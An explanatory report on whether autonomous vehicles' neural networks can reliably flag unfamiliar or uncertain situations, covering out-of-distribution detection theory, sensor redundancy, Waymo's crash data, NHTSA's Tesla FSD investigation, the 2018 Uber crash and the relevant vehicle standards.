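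Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They show that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies at least some fixed distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones. The detector accepts anything within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. Detection is also learnable without a gap if the probability density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar data is smooth enough. However, they confirm that a lack of overlap between the two is not enough by itself, even if the algorithm can request any number of examples.

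This can require too many examples. Suppose a scene has 20 features, each between 0 and 1, familiar scenes can occur anywhere in that range, and $\tau$ is 0.1. Each example then covers at most $0.2^{20}$ of the space, so covering it all takes at least 95 trillion examples. Real scenes occupy a much smaller part of the space, so covering them takes fewer examples. However, feature collapse can give a new object the same features as a familiar one, leaving no gap between them.

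*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the methods themselves don't measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Scores based on softmax outputs or logits measure how unsure a network is about which known label to assign, and scores based on features measure whether an input has unusual features. A network can be unsure about a familiar photograph because it shows several objects, and confident about an unfamiliar object because it strongly resembles one known class.

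Across 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, thresholds on logit-based scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Feature scores can also fail badly. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks detected dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of only 0.537, because its task did not require it to tell dogs from cats.

Li and colleagues tested whether better scores could solve the problem by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with features from the largest network, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on the hardest set was more than 5 points below perfect.

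The usual methods for detecting unfamiliar objects also had limits. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate and would vanish with unlimited data, even though unfamiliar objects would still exist. Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. An extra class for unfamiliar objects worked only on objects similar to those used to train it. A network whose extra class was trained on cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters. Li and colleagues name autonomous driving as a case in which the novelties differ each time.

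Such scores still have some value despite this argument, since a gate that catches a third of unfamiliar objects is safer than one that catches none. When a known object appears in new conditions, such as a pedestrian in light snow, the gate does not have to detect the change. It only has to rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, so the theoretical limits matter most for objects outside the known classes.

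### How much redundancy helps

A vehicle does not have to rely on one network. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls several types of sensor indispensable and cameras alone insufficient. If two channels each miss one hazard in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard once in a million. A developer could check each channel with 3,000 hazards, or 30 million miles if a hazard occurs once every 10,000 miles. Showing the combined rate directly would take 3 million hazards, or 30 billion miles.

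That saving comes entirely from the assumption of independence. Let $p$ be each channel's miss rate and $\beta$ the share of its misses that have a cause common to both channels, such as an error in the labels used to train them. The probability that both miss is then approximately

$$\beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)\,p\bigr)^2$$

| Share of misses with a common cause | Hazards that both channels miss |
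|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

A third channel with the same weakness would barely improve the result in the 10% row, because the common causes already account for nearly all of the joint misses.

Channels can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose each of two channels misses 0.01% of hazards in clear weather and 9% in fog, and 1% of hazards occur in fog. Each still misses about 0.1% overall. If their errors are independent within each kind of weather, both miss about 1 hazard in 12,300, nearly always in fog. If their errors were independent overall, both would miss only 1 in a million. As with calibration, the average doesn't show how much higher the error rate is in some conditions. Radar helps here because fog affects it much less than it affects a camera.

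Redundancy also adds false alarms. If either of two channels can stop the car and each raises 3.6 false alarms an hour, the car may stop needlessly up to 7.2 times an hour. Requiring both to agree before stopping would avoid this, but the car would then miss every hazard that either channel missed.

### A smaller domain and a lower bar

Restricting the operational design domain reduces what a developer has to show. A taxi service that excludes snow, fog and unlit roads might cut the 200 combinations above to 20, and the labelled scenes from 600,000 to 60,000. Lower speeds make both mistakes and sudden stops less harmful. The favourable theorems are also more likely to apply in a smaller domain, because the examples have a narrower range of familiar conditions to cover. However, unexpected objects, such as a sofa in the road, can still appear within the domain, and the car needs a reliable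 way to detect when it is leaving the domain.

Another reply is that a gate only needs to be better than no gate. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) argues similarly that requiring whole vehicles to be nearly flawless before release could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths. In the earlier example, a gate would reduce the number of unflagged hazards a car meets in 200,000 miles from 20 to one.

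The same gate would also cause 24,000 needless interventions over that distance, or about 1,260 for each hazard it caught. If more than one in 1,260 of these interventions did as much harm as an unflagged hazard, for example by causing a collision from behind, the car would be safer without the gate. Before relying on the gate, developers can let it record its decisions without acting on them. This would show how often it would intervene, but not how other drivers would respond to the braking.

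Comparing a car that has a gate with one that doesn't is valid only if both would drive in the same conditions. If a developer uses the gate to justify driving in fog, which the design domain used to exclude, the right comparison is with a car that stays parked in fog. A gate that misses 5% of hazards in fog then makes the service more dangerous than before.

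## What vehicles on public roads rely on and how they have failed

Driverless cars operate on public roads even though neural networks can be overconfident. Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel in 14 cities, and by its own figures its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. To keep its cars safe, Waymo uses several kinds of sensor, restricts where the cars drive and employs people to answer the software's requests for guidance, rather than relying on one network's confidence. When automated cars do fail, the public record seldom includes the confidence scores, so a crash in fog does not prove that a network was overconfident.

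### Fleet size and crash records

Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 357,000 a week, according to state regulators' data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Waymo wants five times as many within 14 months.

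Waymo calculates its own safety record from the crash reports that US law requires it to file. The figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. The table compares Waymo's crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

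| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference over all miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 55 fewer (95%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 fewer (82%) |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 357 fewer (82%) |

The 95% reduction means Waymo's vehicles had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exact. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this count if it cannot obtain the police report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%, so missing reports could change the figure but are unlikely to hide enough crashes to make Waymo worse than human drivers.

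The injury figure depends more on the benchmark. Waymo raises the human benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The benchmark was also much higher in San Francisco (6.71) than in Los Angeles (2.49), which is the main reason Waymo's reduction was 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities were much closer, at 0.67 and 0.86.

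Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so there is nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. This could account for part of the reduction in injuries, but it cannot easily account for the equally large reduction in airbag crashes, which depend much less on how many people are aboard.

Waymo's improvement over human drivers was smallest in front-to-rear crashes. It had 88 such crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected from human drivers. For injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, the reduction was 96%. Harm from needless braking would likely show up in front-to-rear crashes, but the published totals do not separate cars that Waymo hit from cars that hit Waymo, or give the reason for braking.

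The record also has a limited scope, since the human benchmarks exclude motorways and, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out, Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Within those limits, the record is strong evidence that driverless cars can operate safely without developers first curing overconfidence, but only weak evidence that the networks are well calibrated, because it reflects the performance of the whole vehicle.

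No comparable record exists for Tesla's driver-assistance system, in which a person supervises the car and may prevent its crashes. Citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to the US road safety regulator in June that Tesla appeared to have promoted the system with misleading and incomplete statistics.

### What Waymo relies on besides confidence

Waymo's latest sensor set has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars, and microphones that can pick up sirens. The company's public safety report describes a separate collision-avoidance system, which scans the road around the car and can slow or stop it if the main system fails to respond. When a camera network labels a blocked lane "clear" with confidence 0.99, the car will hit the obstacle only if the other sensors and the collision-avoidance system also fail. How often that happens depends on how many misses have a common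 cause, as in the redundancy calculation in the previous section.

Waymo maps each area in detail before offering driverless rides there. The map contains the lanes, kerbs and traffic signals, so the networks do not have to infer the road layout from scratch. They still have to detect changes made since the mapping, such as new roadworks.

The company also expands its operational design domain in stages. In July 2026, Waymo was about to begin driving without a human specialist in four new cities, at first only for employees. Its new Hyundai IONIQ 5 cars still had a specialist on board. In Dallas, the company planned driverless tests on motorways before offering those routes to the public. It carries out a formal safety review before deployment. These steps give staff a chance to find unfamiliar conditions before passengers encounter them, although a rare object may not appear during testing.

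When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote worker, for example whether a lane is closed. The worker sees the car's camera images and sends an answer. Waymo says that in its service this answer is advice and the software keeps control of the driving. Remote help suits problems that can wait, because a worker who needs 10 seconds to understand the scene cannot prevent a collision two seconds away. If the car cannot continue, it can stop without waiting for a person.

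These documents lack the figures needed to judge a confidence gate. Waymo's safety data list crashes and miles, but not the calibration error of its networks, the uncertainty at which a car asks for help, or how many requests are unnecessary. Its description of the separate collision check gives neither a miss rate nor an estimate of how often the check and the main system miss the same object. Outsiders can compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, but they cannot tell how much of the difference comes from good confidence estimates.

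### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

The most relevant investigation concerns Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Since then, FSD has had a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when camera visibility is inadequate and warn the driver. This detection system has the same purpose as a confidence gate, with the driver as the fallback.

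The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It opened the case, PE24031, with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). NHTSA initially described the possible defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026 it had narrowed the question to whether FSD detects that its vision has deteriorated and warns the driver in time.

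| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | The fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla files its report of the crash |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins developing an update to degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens PE24031, with four crashes and 2.4 million vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to EA26002, with nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 detailed requests |
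| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for eight of them to 23 September |

By the end of the first phase, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, still including one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its vision, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels 27 metres in one second, so a driver who is warned one second before impact and needs a second and a half to react will not have touched the brake.

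Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions where FSD either did not detect the conditions or did not warn the driver in time. In each crash, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This combination is dangerous because the driver gets no timely warning when the system is failing to detect what is ahead.

Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. "Affected" does not necessarily mean prevented. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the paper that opened the second phase, extends the concern to the updated system and lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

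The nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles cannot be converted into a crash rate, because nobody has published how many miles FSD drove in fog, glare or dust. NHTSA also believes that the count may be missing crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that Tesla maintains that FSD assists the driver, who must stay attentive and intervene when needed. Tesla tells drivers in its owner's manuals to keep their hands on the wheel. In April 2025, it announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it says removes the loss of vision caused by glare.

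NHTSA has asked Tesla whether it stands by those instructions in its manuals and how they fit with its public statements. The agency's July letter quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and a company post that FSD can drive in a whiteout. A driver who believes these posts is less likely to take over before an alert, which makes a missed alert more dangerous.

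The crash findings are consistent with an overconfident network, but there are other possible explanations. Tesla may have trained the degradation detector on too few images of glare or dust. It may have set the threshold too high in order to avoid needless warnings. Or the detector may have worked but triggered an alert that was too easy to overlook.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert and the number of training images showing fog, glare and dust. It also asks how often two versions of the detector raised false alarms and how often they missed poor visibility. Another question is about a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Such changes matter because even a perfectly calibrated detector would be of little use if drivers did not notice its warnings.

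The letter also includes questions about what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. Drivers would notice fewer false warnings within weeks, but any extra misses would show up only in rare crashes.

NHTSA also asks for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of cameras and the design of the degradation detector. The agency does not describe the document's contents in its letter, and the title alone is not proof that radar would have prevented the nine crashes.

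Tesla asked for more time to answer several of the most informative requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gives it until 23 September for eight of them, including those on alert thresholds, false braking and the radar document. The counts of false alarms and misses for the two detector versions were still due on 12 August. An engineering analysis such as EA26002 can lead to a recall, but NHTSA may close it without one. The documents published up to the August memo establish that warnings came late or not at all, but they do not include the scores that would show whether the network's confidence was too high.

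The question matters more for Tesla's driverless cars, which have no driver to warn. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no conventional steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). EA26002 covers only the versions of FSD that a driver supervises. When a Cybercab's detector recognises poor visibility, the car has to slow or stop by itself, and if the detector misses it, there is no driver to correct the error.

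### The 2018 Uber crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself with a safety operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed what the software did in the seconds before the crash.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 43 miles per hour. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later changed to "bicycle" before changing again. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated any object labelled "other" as stationary,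 so while she had that label it did not predict that she would move into the car's lane.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in such situations, because earlier versions had braked too often for false alarms. During that second, the car drove about 19 metres without emergency braking. It began to slow 0.2 seconds before the impact and hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour.

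Without the delay, the car could have slowed to about 15 miles per hour by the point of impact. This estimate assumes braking at 7 metres per second squared over the full distance the car covered in the last 1.2 seconds, and it ignores the time the brakes need to respond. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, which removed an independent check.

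According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator was distracted by a mobile phone and did not watch the road. It also criticised Uber's inadequate safety assessment and poor supervision of operators. The record points to faults in the tracking and braking rules, but does not establish that the network was overconfident in any of its labels. The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty that the planner could have used. A system that is unsure whether an object is a vehicle, a bicycle or something else should still retain the object's history of movement towards the car's lane.

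The one-second delay resembles the rule of waiting for two refusals in a row before stopping. Both reduce false alarms but slow the response to real hazards. Better calibration might have let Uber's software tell false alarms from real hazards without waiting, but the software would also have needed to keep its record of Herzberg's path when it changed her label.

### School buses, roadworks and smoke

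In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The school district in Austin then reported at least 19 cases in which Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses, some of them after a software update meant to prevent this. Waymo recalled its software in December.

A car can pass a stopped school bus for several reasons. The network may fail to detect the stop arm. It may detect the arm, but the planner may apply the wrong rule or treat the bus as finished loading too early. A remote worker may also give a wrong answer. Only the failure to detect the arm could be a case of misplaced confidence. The number of illegal passes does not show which failure occurred, although the repetition suggests a common cause.

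In 2026, Waymo issued a recall over construction zones, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued one over smoke. A network is likely to meet unfamiliar images in both conditions, but that does not show that overconfidence was the cause. In a construction zone, a car may recognise every cone and still follow a map that shows the closed lane as open. In smoke, a lidar may detect a solid object where there is none, and the car may stop in a dangerous place. To tell whether the network was overconfident, an investigator would need its confidence scores at the time and the share of similar predictions that were right.

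### When many cars ask for help at once

Caution can also cause failures. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service.

According to Waymo, its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. The power cut led to a sudden rise in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers. The waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

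Invented figures show how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and enough remote staff to answer 100 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every 20 minutes of driving. The fleet then makes about 50 requests a minute, which staff can answer almost at once. During a power cut, each car asks once every 5 minutes of driving.

| | Normal day | Power cut |
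|---|---|---|
| Requests a minute if all cars keep moving | 50 | 200 |
| Requests that staff can answer a minute | 100 | 100 |
| Typical wait once the queue settles | under a minute | about 5 minutes |
| Cars waiting at any time | few | about 500 |

Requests only quadruple, but half the fleet stops. The queue then stops growing because waiting cars send no further requests. A developer who planned for the average number of requests, assuming that cars need help at different times, would not expect this. A power cut, a snowstorm or a faulty software update can make all the cars need help at once.

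The fault in the outage was that the cars requested more confirmations than the available staff could handle. This is not evidence that Waymo's networks were overconfident, and it does not prove that they were underconfident, because a rule may require a car to ask for confirmation even when it recognises a dark light with high confidence. A cautious gate has a similar effect if it refuses too often, so its fallback must be able to handle many refusals at once. Stopping in the middle of a junction may also be more dangerous than crossing it slowly, particularly when fire engines need to get through.

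This limit on remote help will matter more as fleets grow. If Waymo increases its fleet from 4,000 to 20,000 cars, it will need either five times as much remote capacity or cars that request help one-fifth as often to keep waiting times the same. To make fewer requests without missing more hazards, the cars must rank situations by risk more accurately, so confidence estimates could become more important to driverless services.

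### What rules and standards require

Several standards and regulations require developers to consider what a driving system cannot do. They concern the behaviour of the whole vehicle or the developer's safety process, and none of the four discussed here sets a maximum calibration error for a network.

**ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, such as when the sun dazzles a camera. Developers following the standard identify such situations, test how the system behaves in them, search for ones they have not thought of, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They might use calibration tests as evidence, but they can also reduce the risk with other sensors or a narrower operational design domain.

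**ISO/PAS 8800** applies the same kind of reasoning to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers the data used for training and testing, the safety properties that a learned component needs, and the argument that the component has them. A developer who lets a network's confidence control braking would have good reason to include calibration among those properties. The developer still chooses the measure, test conditions and acceptable error. ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

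**UN Regulation 157** is more specific and covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision, originally at up to 60 km/h and now at up to 130 km/h. They must detect conditions that shorten the range of their sensors and compensate for them, for example by slowing down, handing control back or refusing to switch on. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. It may normally begin this manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the request.

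In those 10 seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The system therefore has to recognise most of its limits well in advance, or deal with the danger itself while the driver gets ready. An alert immediately before impact, like those in the Tesla crashes, would not give a driver that time. However, Regulation 157 does not apply to those crashes, because FSD requires constant supervision and the US does not use the UN system of vehicle approval.

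**The UN's newer rules on automated driving** cover a wider range of vehicles, including ones without a driver. The developer must have a system for managing safety, present a safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough), and monitor the vehicle's performance in service. The vehicle must recognise when it is nearing the limits of its operational design domain and respond safely. An authority could ask for calibration results as part of the safety case, but the rules do not prescribe a calibration score.

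In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls afterwards. NHTSA has asked Tesla for more detail about how a confidence gate works than any of these rules require, including the threshold itself and counts of false alarms and misses. It made these requests after nine crashes, but a rule could require the same evidence before release.

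Regulators would find it hard to set a fixed limit on calibration error, because a detector's measured error depends on the metric, the confidence threshold and the road conditions. A detector could also meet the limit while missing half the pedestrians. Regulators could instead require developers to report missed hazards and needless interventions separately for fog, glare, darkness and other listed conditions. These reports would show how the gate affects driving without requiring every developer to use the same kind of confidence score.
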